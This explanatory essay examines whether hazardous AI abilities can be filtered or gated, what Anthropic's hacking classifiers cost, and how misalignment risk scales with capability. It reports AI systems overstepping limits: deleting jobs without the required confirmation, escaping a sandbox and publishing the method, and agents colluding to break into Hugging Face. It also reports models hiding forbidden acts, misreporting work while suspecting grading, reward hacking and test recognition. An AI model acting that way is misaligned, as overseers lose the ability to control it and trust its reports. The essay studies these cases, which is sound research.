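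When the researchers labelled only half the training data, their model without the relevant modules was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. The modules therefore handled missing labels much better, but 60% is still a lot of knowledge to leave behind. (It would be a slowdown of about 1.7-fold, though Rathi and Radford calculate theirs differently.)

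Removal became more effective as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for the larger models, because Roland and colleagues trained each of them only once and the largest gave an odd result for the virology knowledge it was meant to keep. They also acknowledge that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap a lot, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

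### Keeping the knowledge behind a gate

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, leave the hazardous knowledge in the model and try to control when the model reveals it. In their method, Token Inoculation, the developer puts a marker before hazardous sentences during training. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company running the model controls the marker and never gives it to the public.

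The largest models they tested had 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for one of these models, with general knowledge averaged over biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Version of the model | Correct on WMDP biology | Correct on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Trained only to refuse | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
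| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Refusals count as wrong answers in the table, so a score can fall below 25%. Token Inoculation's lead over RMU is modest there, but it was clearer when the models had to write their own answers. RMU's model hardly ever refused and usually gave wrong answers, but 13.8% of its answers to hazardous questions still contained usable details, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation and 45% for the original model.

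The gate also blocks legitimate users. In the written test, the model with Token Inoculation refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, while the original model refused none. The model trained only to refuse did worse, refusing 48%, but a virologist would probably still not accept the Token Inoculation model as equivalent to the original.

Lee and colleagues think a model refuses more precisely when it has more knowledge of the hazardous subject. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, models with more knowledge of hazardous biology after training were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54.

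This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that a token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one. The two results are compatible if refusing a whole subject is easier than refusing part of it. A model that has never seen medical words can treat them as unfamiliar and refuse. But their filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, and separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology requires distinctions at least that fine.

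Token Inoculation offers no protection once someone has the model's parameters, and Lee and colleagues designed it only for models that companies run on their own computers. A company worried about theft would have more reason to filter its training data, while one that mainly served biologists might prefer Token Inoculation.

### Why toxicity is different

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. In 2025, two groups (Maini and colleagues, and Kenneth Li and colleagues) trained models on data with harmful or toxic text removed, then gave them ordinary safety training. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. The two groups suspected that a model needs some knowledge of bad behaviour to avoid it.

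O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily guess it. But a model that has learned ordinary English already has the words for an insult and could put them together without having read an example. For the same reason, it can't rely on unfamiliar words to recognize a toxic request. This explanation fits the results but is still a hypothesis.

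If it is right, filtering should be less effective against misalignment than against dangerous facts, because deceiving someone requires no rare knowledge. Rathi and Radford are more hopeful, and suspect that their results extend to filtering out text about misaligned AI or about how developers test models. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by adding stories of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, which suggests that adding text may shape a model's tendencies more than removing it does.

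### Looking it up or working it out

A model can also get knowledge that was missing from its training by reading a document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. The researchers think this adds little danger when the information is easy to find, since a person with the same search tool could read it without the model. It could even be useful, because a company could keep sensitive documents in a separate library and open it only to trusted customers. The danger is greater when a public document is too difficult for the person to understand but the model can explain it.

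Preventing a model from working out missing knowledge would be harder, as Yudkowsky and Soares's Beth worked out her route to the hardware store. Rathi and Radford warn that larger models might pick up a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few that a user supplies. Filtering could then become less effective above some model size, although so far it has become more effective with each larger size tested. They think filtering would still help, because a model would have to reason about the subject at length to work out an answer, which would give a safety classifier more to detect.

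The protein experiments give some evidence about which knowledge a model can reconstruct. Filtering harmed predictions about whether a mutation helps a virus function more than predictions about whether it keeps a viral protein stable. Stability may depend more on rules that all proteins share, which a model can learn from the proteins of bacteria or mice. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, predictions got worse mostly for those families, so examples from other families were a poor replacement.

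But these models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and none of the filtered language models could do months of independent research. It's also unclear how model size affects the amount of training needed to undo the filtering. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training tokens to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share, at least for predicting masked parts of proteins. But Maiwald and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford had trained larger models on more.

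Medicine, Spanish and viral proteins are also stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, convenient because researchers can say roughly which text belongs to them. WMDP tests whether a model knows facts related to biological threats, not whether it could plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about a subject, which may not be the text that teaches the ability they want to remove.

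That gap matters more for reasoning skills than for facts. A developer can remove the documents that describe a particular virus, but no small set of documents teaches a model to follow a long argument or notice a mistake. The same problem could arise if a developer left cyber tasks out of a commercial model's training, since ordinary programming would still teach the model how software breaks.

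## Can a dangerous skill be split from a useful one in a deployed model?

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic released several models that were all good at programming but differed widely in how well they could attack software. Its test results are the best public evidence on whether a developer can separate those two skills in a commercial model. Most of the tests are Anthropic's own, though, and the company benefits if people believe its models are both capable and safe.

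Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's researchers did not explicitly train the model to attack software. They attribute its hacking skill to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same gains made it better at repairing flaws.

Mythos Preview improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but almost never exploited one by itself. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

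A later test had a similar result. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, gave several models 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. All the models could trigger the flaws, but with the standard tools, only Mythos Preview took full control of the component, succeeding with 21 of the flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI points out that the companies' praise for the model doesn't necessarily show a huge jump in that ability.

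This record suits the view that the danger is the capability itself, although Anthropic had not reported any attempt to hold the skill back.

Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, later in April. During training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skill. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at difficult programming. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, interprets its test results as showing about the same hacking skill as before. The efforts may have prevented an increase in hacking skill that would otherwise have come with better programming. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't compare the model with a version trained without those efforts, so the improvement in programming may instead have been too small to affect hacking.

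### One model, two products

In June, Anthropic tried instead to separate the harm at the point of use. It released one new model as two products, described in a joint system card (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two have identical parameters, but Fable 5 has additional safety classifiers.

The classifiers for hacking follow the design of Anthropic's next-generation Constitutional Classifiers, which run a check that takes little compute on every request before a fuller one. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the app notifies the user. Companies that build Fable 5 into their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and work on building the most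 advanced AI models.

Fable 5's parameters still contain all the dangerous skill. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state would have a significant chance of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the parameters. It does not think such states currently prioritize this.

Public access to the model also depended on officials trusting the classifiers. Three days after the launch, the US government learned that outside researchers had found a way past one safeguard, and imposed export controls on both products. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which less capable models could also do. If that is right, a minor failure to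 separate dangerous skills from useful ones left every customer without Fable 5 for 19 days.

### Opus 5 as a natural experiment

Claude Opus 5, released in July, comes closest to testing whether the two skills can be separated in a commercial model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training it on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is still about as good as Fable 5 at ordinary programming. On the CursorBench programming test, its score at the highest setting was within 0.5% of Fable 5's best. If hacking skill simply follows from programming skill, Opus 5 should attack software about as well as Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.

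The table combines results from the system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic tested the models with their safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
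| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| CyScenarioBench: simulated attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | Not reported |

OSS-Fuzz is the most relevant test because it measures both finding flaws and exploiting them on the same software. The model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. It earns partial credit for crashing a program and full credit for taking control of it. Opus 5 found flaws almost exactly as often as Mythos 5 but completed less than a third as many exploits.

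Those exploit counts are small enough that, if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 about one time in 20. The Firefox result is much more reliable because it rests on hundreds of attempts. The gap also varies by test, with Opus 5 69% behind Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz exploits, 41% behind on Firefox and 25% behind on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when the models had two hours, but thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that it fell behind when they had six.

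The three models may have tied at finding flaws partly because of the test. Mythos 5.1 is clearly better than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, yet it also scored close to 80% at finding them. If the remaining fifth of the targets are too hard for all three models, or can't be solved within the test's limits, OSS-Fuzz can't show which model is best at finding flaws.

Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep hacking skill out of a model. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of the training of both models, but Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets, and its full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Much of this skill apparently came from general progress, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of a system that learns well.

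Exploits are also only one way into a computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks, and Anthropic reprints its findings. On one network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On another, which had basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model. Its average there was lower than Mythos 5's, however. The networks contained outdated software and reused passwords, as real ones often do, so an attacker could get far without inventing a new exploit. They had no human defenders, so the results may overstate the danger to a well-run company. The results still suggest that one model can be much worse than another at exploits and yet almost as useful to some criminals.

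We also can't tell how much of the remaining gap is due to leaving cyber tasks out of training. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, so it may be a smaller model, and their training differed in other ways. Opus 4.6 was also much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, so exploiting may be a harder skill that every model acquires later. In that case, Opus 5 would be at an earlier stage of the same development as Mythos 5, and its successors would catch up at exploiting flaws however carefully Anthropic chose their training tasks.

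Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview makes that explanation more plausible. If that model became so good at exploits without explicit training, a lack of such training can't be the whole reason Opus 5 is worse at them. A second version of Opus 5, trained with cyber tasks, would help settle the question.

On this evidence, hacking skill can be partly separated from programming skill, though the separation may not last. It suits most programmers, who want to find and fix flaws and seldom need to attack anything. But penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, need to build exploits. Software teams also sometimes need an exploit to show that a flaw is serious enough to fix first.

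### What the classifiers cost

What the classifiers cost honest customers depends on how often they trigger and on how much worse the fallback model is. If *f* is the share of tasks that go to the fallback model, *p* the main model's success rate on those tasks and *p*′ the fallback model's, the overall success rate falls by

*f*(*p* − *p*′)

In June, *f* was large for some kinds of work. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of programming through typed commands, triggered a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was still only slightly behind Mythos 5 on almost all the programming tests, so Opus 4.8 must have done nearly as well on the rerouted tasks, perhaps because it often took over work that Fable 5 had already begun. If Opus 4.8 had been 20 points worse on those tasks, Fable 5's overall score would have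 fallen by about 4 points.

By September the difference was easy to see on a newer version of the test, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to the technology site TechSpot. The two have the same parameters, so apart from chance the safeguards account for the difference, which is about 8% of Mythos 5.1's score. Opus 4.8 was still the fallback for hacking requests, so as the main model improved, each false alarm could lower the quality of the answer more.

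A better fallback model would reduce that loss, but the fallback has to be weak in the subject the classifiers screen for. Opus 5 would be more useful to programmers as a fallback than Opus 4.8, but it is also far better at exploits. A developer that reroutes dangerous requests therefore needs a model with good general abilities and limited dangerous ones. If models keep getting better at hacking as their general abilities improve, such a model will be harder to find.

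Fable 5's safeguards were bluntest in biology, where they blocked almost all requests at launch. A patient who wanted a blood test explained would get an answer from the weaker model instead. On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026).

Patients, students and doctors got most of the benefit. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to a weaker model, which since July has been Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. The people who lose most are therefore among those whose work would do the most good, though life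 scientists can apply for looser safeguards.

How serious this drawback is depends on the alternative. Anthropic says that without the broad classifier it would have had to delay general access by weeks or months. Novelists and accountants got a better model sooner, and the biologists who had to use the weaker one were no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing.

In programming, Anthropic made its safeguards less disruptive partly by allowing more. It expected Opus 5's classifiers for hacking to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. (This is separate from the reduction in biology fallbacks, which is also about 85%.) Opus 5 is allowed to search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that most customers receive. A company usually has the source code of its own software, while an attacker often has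 only the compiled program.

The rule only roughly separates attackers from defenders. Anyone, including an attacker, can read the source code of open-source software, and a security team may need to check a compiled program from a supplier that won't share its source.

Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 in September. The new model's classifiers block far fewer harmless programming requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. As developers gain experience, they make classifiers more precise, so fewer harmless requests are blocked, but each more capable model gives its developer a reason to block more. From June to September, the gain in precision had the larger effect.

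A classifier's false alarm can do the most damage during an attack. As thezvi understands the reports, Hugging Face responded to the July break-in using only the ordinary commercial version of Claude, with no exemption for security work. Anthropic offers such exemptions through its Cyber Verification Program, and thezvi blames Hugging Face for not getting one. That criticism is fair for a large technology company, but a hospital that discovers an intruder in its network at midnight can't wait for someone to approve its application. Anthropic counts responding to an attack as harmless work that its classifiers should allow, but responders have to feed the attacker's own code and commands into the model, which makes their requests look like an attack.

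### Do fewer false alarms let more harm through?

A dangerous skill can be split from a useful one in a deployed model. For example, a classifier might screen a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it lets 10 harmful requests through and interrupts about 200,000 harmless ones. The developer could cut the false alarms by 85% by making the classifier less sensitive, but if it then caught only 90% of the harmful requests, 100 would get through instead of 10. A better classifier could cut the false alarms by the same amount and still catch 99% of the harmful requests.

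Anthropic's changes seem to have been mostly improvements of the second kind. For biology, it rewrote the rules that define harmful content, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It says the new version still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate. For hacking, Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as large a share of Anthropic's harmful examples as Fable 5's, and Fable 5.1's scored at the top of the scale.

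There are reasons to be cautious about these results. If a classifier gets full marks on a test, that test can't show whether the next version is any worse. The examples also come from Anthropic, while attackers look for requests that nobody there thought of. And some of the reduction came from changing what counts as harmful. Before July, the classifiers were supposed to block requests to search source code for flaws. Now they are supposed to allow them, so a criminal who uses Opus 5 to search an open-source program for flaws isn't counted as a miss.

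Anthropic has sometimes had to make a model less useful to make it safer. In June it trained a classifier to close the gap in Fable 5's safeguards. The classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic accepted these false alarms because it wanted a safety margin around harmful requests, so that a small failure should expose only material that was probably harmless. By September it had found no severe, easily used way past Fable 5.1's safeguards, and it describes breaking them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

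### Who gets the full skill

OpenAI also reserves its models' strongest hacking abilities for selected users. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release a model similar to Mythos Preview only to a small set of companies, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its own risk scale. A later Axios report, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company plans to loosen the restrictions for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

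Both companies have kept the skill in their best models and restricted who can use it. They may not know how to remove it without making the models worse at programming, or they may have kept it because defenders want it too, even if removing it would be easy. Their choice is therefore only weak evidence that hacking and programming can't be separated inside a model.

Anthropic's third way of separating the benefit from the danger is to sell the results of the skill. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, but only vetted users can work with Mythos 5.1 directly. Claude Security resembles one of Drexler's services. It is more suitable for a company that wants its software repaired than for one that needs to investigate an intruder or test a client's network.

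The lead that makes vetting worthwhile may be short. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

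## Does misalignment matter less or more as models improve?

Vetting customers does little about misalignment. The expected harm from misalignment depends on how often a model acts against human intent, how much damage such an act can do, and how much access the model has.

Let *r* be the share of tasks in which the model acts against intent, *a* the share in which it has access to something important, and *d* the average damage when both are true. Over *N* tasks, the expected harm is

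*H* = *N* × *r* × *a* × *d*

Suppose an older model acts against intent in 50 of every million tasks and has access to something important in a tenth of those 50. Five acts then do damage, at $1,000 each, for a total of $5,000. Its successor acts against intent a fifth as often, but it is much more skilled, so each harmful act does 20 times the damage. With the same access, one act does $20,000 of damage. A count of bad acts would show a large improvement even though expected harm has risen fourfold.

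People usually give a better-behaved model more access because they trust it more. If the owner raised the share of sensitive tasks from 10% to 30%, expected harm would reach $60,000. Cutting the share to 2.5% would bring the harm back to $5,000, but the model would then do only a quarter of the sensitive work it does at 10%.

The formula also assumes that bad acts are spread evenly over sensitive and trivial tasks. A model that misbehaved only when it saw a good opportunity would do far more harm, even if it misbehaved no more often. If all 10 of the new model's bad acts occurred in tasks where it had access to something important, they would cost $200,000.

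People who see misalignment as a defect mostly discuss *r*, while those who think the capability itself is the danger mostly discuss *d* and *a*. Both groups could be right about the factors they discuss.

### Bringing the rate down

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 is good evidence that developers can reduce *r*. The company had another model probe Opus 5 in about 3,200 sessions, some with real tools on an isolated computer, and had Mythos 5 score several dozen kinds of behaviour. Opus 5 did better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic called it "our most aligned model to date".

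Opus 5 is also nearly as good at programming as Anthropic's best models, so its better behaviour didn't come with an obvious loss of ability. That favours the defect view and is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. But Anthropic hasn't published results for a version of Opus 5 without the alignment training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much ability, if any, the training removed.

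The audit's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the scenarios are designed to provoke bad behaviour and don't resemble ordinary use. Opus 5 didn't score best on every measure, and ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one session its instructions required fresh confirmation before any deletion, but it decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough and deleted 120 jobs.

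Opus 5's record in real use also improved less than its audit scores. Anthropic monitors how its staff use new models, and it caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It caught Mythos 5, which had done worse in the audit, about as often.

In another test, which included an early version of Opus 5, the UK's AISI gave models a record of work in which they had apparently begun to undermine an AI safety project, and measured how often they continued to undermine it. It also asked them to distinguish records of real use from artificial copies, where guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results, which Anthropic reprints.

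| Model | Carried on undermining the research | Told real use from a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 72% |
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 84% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 0.1% | 95% |

Mythos 5 carried on eight times as often as Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 did so about a hundredth as often as Mythos 5. If this behaviour simply came with capability, Opus 5's rate should have been close to Mythos 5's. The rate seems to depend more on the details of training, as the defect view predicts. But a developer that was trying to make its models safer still released one that did much worse than its predecessor, which is less comforting.

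AI may take over some of the repair work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research, had mitigated ten target failures. But someone has to identify a failure before it can become a target, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows how hard that can be.

### Best aligned and most dangerous

In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release on essentially every measure it had. In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Deceptive behaviour had fallen by more than half since Opus 4.6, as had the success rate of attempts to misuse the model in tests.

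Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Likewise, a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. It also tends to solve problems in ways users find hard to follow, and it is reliable enough that they stop watching closely.

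Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents while using the model, nearly all of them with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In a test, another version was told to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions did something they seemed to know was forbidden and then tried to hide it.

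Even these versions took unwanted actions less often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic is fairly confident that they were trying to finish their assigned tasks and had no hidden goal.

These incidents fit MIRI's argument that customers pay for persistence and that persistence leads a system to get round obstacles. But after Anthropic changed the training, it saw no comparably severe behaviour in the final version. The most common complaint from staff about that version was that it still kept going when it should have waited for a person, which is the fault closest to what makes the model useful.

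Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) estimates risk from how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. It concludes that the risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic would probably rate the risk higher still for a much more capable model with the same tendencies, so it says safety measures must improve faster. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi agrees that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities. He adds that people wrongly lower their estimate of the risk each time a model is released without a disaster.

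The same reasoning can justify using a worse-behaved model. When Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Opus 5's classifiers block, the combined system scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 can do less damage.

### What the risk ratings mean

Anthropic's overall risk ratings have gone up while its models' alignment scores have mostly improved. It rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from Opus 5 as "very low", but warned, as it had for Mythos Preview, that the risk was higher than for earlier models. In September, it rated the risk from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "low", and it gave the same rating to Opus 5.5, released later that month.

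Anthropic attributes the change in its rating to "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed incidents in tests of hacking skill. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's own models had broken into three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly. The new rating therefore mostly reflects Anthropic's discovery that it knew less than it had thought, and does not show that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5.

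The ratings are also coarse. Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to them, so a fourfold rise in expected harm, as in the example above, might not change the rating. In June, Anthropic corrected a system card whose summary had "low" where the main text had "very low". And Anthropic rates its own products, although outside groups test some of them.

### How failures change with capability

A small fault in training can affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

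The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the trained model did not become misaligned in this way. GPT-4o seems to have learned from the first set of examples that it was the sort of assistant that harms people, a much broader lesson than how to write bad code. The smaller GPT-4o-mini showed almost none of this effect.

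Both views can cite this result. The ability to draw broad conclusions from narrow examples makes a model valuable, but it can also turn a small training mistake into a general problem. However, the fault has a known cause, and changing the context removed it. Anthropic checks its training for behaviour that might spread like this. As a backup, it uses inoculation prompting, telling a model during training that a bad shortcut is allowed so that taking it doesn't teach the model to break rules.

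Flawed rewards cause a related problem. Developers can't directly reward a model for doing what people want, so they reward something that they can measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had language models pursue an imperfect score while a separate, better judge tracked true quality. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, true quality followed the formula

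*Q* = *s*(α − β*s*)

where *s* measures how hard they selected, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, quality rises to 2 when *s* is 2 and falls back to zero when *s* is 4, although the imperfect score keeps improving.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether misalignment gets worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and did worse at the real task. In one of their traffic simulations, the reward was the average speed. A more capable agent learned to stop cars from joining the motorway, which kept the average high but left the drivers trying to join waiting.

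All of these systems were far weaker than today's. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for training tasks that might reward seeking power, and asked an early version of the model to score each task from 0 to 100. No task scored above 18. This is mild evidence that current training doesn't directly teach models to gather resources, though a model may not be a reliable judge of its own training. Anthropic also accepts that rewarding long-term planning could in theory lead to power-seeking even if every training task looked harmless.

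### Do capable models fail coherently?

The harm a failing model does depends partly on whether its failures serve a consistent aim. Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by running models on the same task many times. They split the error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

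Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model answers 95 half the time and 115 the other half. Its average answer is 105, so the squared bias is 25. The variance is 100, which makes the incoherence 100/125, or 80%. A model that always answered 90 would have an incoherence of zero.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models failed more incoherently than smaller ones. The researchers expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a bad goal.

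This counts against the most alarming version of the view that capability is the danger, in which a model misbehaves selectively, when it matters most. Incoherent failures would fall about equally on sensitive and trivial tasks, so multiplying the averages would give a fair estimate of harm. But incoherence measures the random share of the error, not the error's size. If 90% of a model's failures were random and 10% served a consistent aim, the 10% could still do most of the damage.

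Anthropic also considers coherent misalignment more dangerous, since a model with one consistent bad aim could find the best opportunities and combine small acts into a larger plan. But such misalignment would be easier to catch in an audit because it would show up in more situations. A model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances might behave well in every test without needing to hide anything.

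### The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6.1 Astra

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how the three factors can rise together. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

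That is 58% of the agents, whereas Anthropic reports rates below 0.01% for attempts to get round restrictions in ordinary use. The two figures measure different things, but comparing them shows why an average rate can mislead. Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same situation, and these copies could also influence one another. If a one-in-10,000 situation sets off hundreds of agents at once, the average rate may look tiny until the accident happens.

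The agents could do damage because they had the hacking skills that the test was designed to measure. OpenAI had meant to give them no access to Hugging Face, so their access depended on whether they were skilled enough to get past the barriers. In the formula, *a* would then rise with capability even if nobody gave the model new permissions.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. That motive looks like a defect, because flawed rewards would produce a preoccupation with scores. The scale of the result came from the agents' capability, since a weaker model with the same preoccupation could not have broken into anything.

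Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A leading developer's newest model can therefore still have an unacceptable *r*, even when the company has had every reason to reduce it. Public reports don't give the rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it was higher than in earlier models or OpenAI had become stricter.

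OpenAI dealt with the problem by allowing no public access to the model, which also deprived customers of its benefits. If it later releases an equally capable model that stays within its scope, the fault will look like a fixable defect. If the repaired model is much worse at long tasks, that would be some of the best evidence yet that the danger is inseparable from the capability.

### Tests that models may recognise

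Nearly all the evidence for a falling rate comes from tests, and models are getting better at recognising them. AISI's table shows that when models were asked to tell real use from a copy, accuracy rose from 72% for Opus 4.7 to 95% for Opus 5. But without being asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of AISI's ordinary trials and 2.8% of those that began with sabotage under way.

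A model might also suspect it is being tested and not say so. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal calculations and found signs that it privately considered this possibility in about 29% of the transcripts from its main tests. In another case, Opus 5 was checking expenses, with instructions that didn't mention grading. It counted one receipt twice and never pointed this out. Its written reasoning gave no hint of a grader, but a tool that translates a model's internal calculations into words produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care". Another AI system does the translation, so it may be wrong.

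Researchers can partly test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Mythos Preview that are linked to recognising tests, then ran the tests again. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions, so the ordinary results had somewhat understated these tendencies. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably reveal a model that behaved well only when it noticed a test.

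Even a model that couldn't recognise tests could pass them by luck. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of tasks, testers need about 3/*p* trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That means 30,000 trials for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and 3 million for one that occurs once in a million. An audit of 3,200 sessions would probably miss both, unless its scenarios made the behaviour much more likely.

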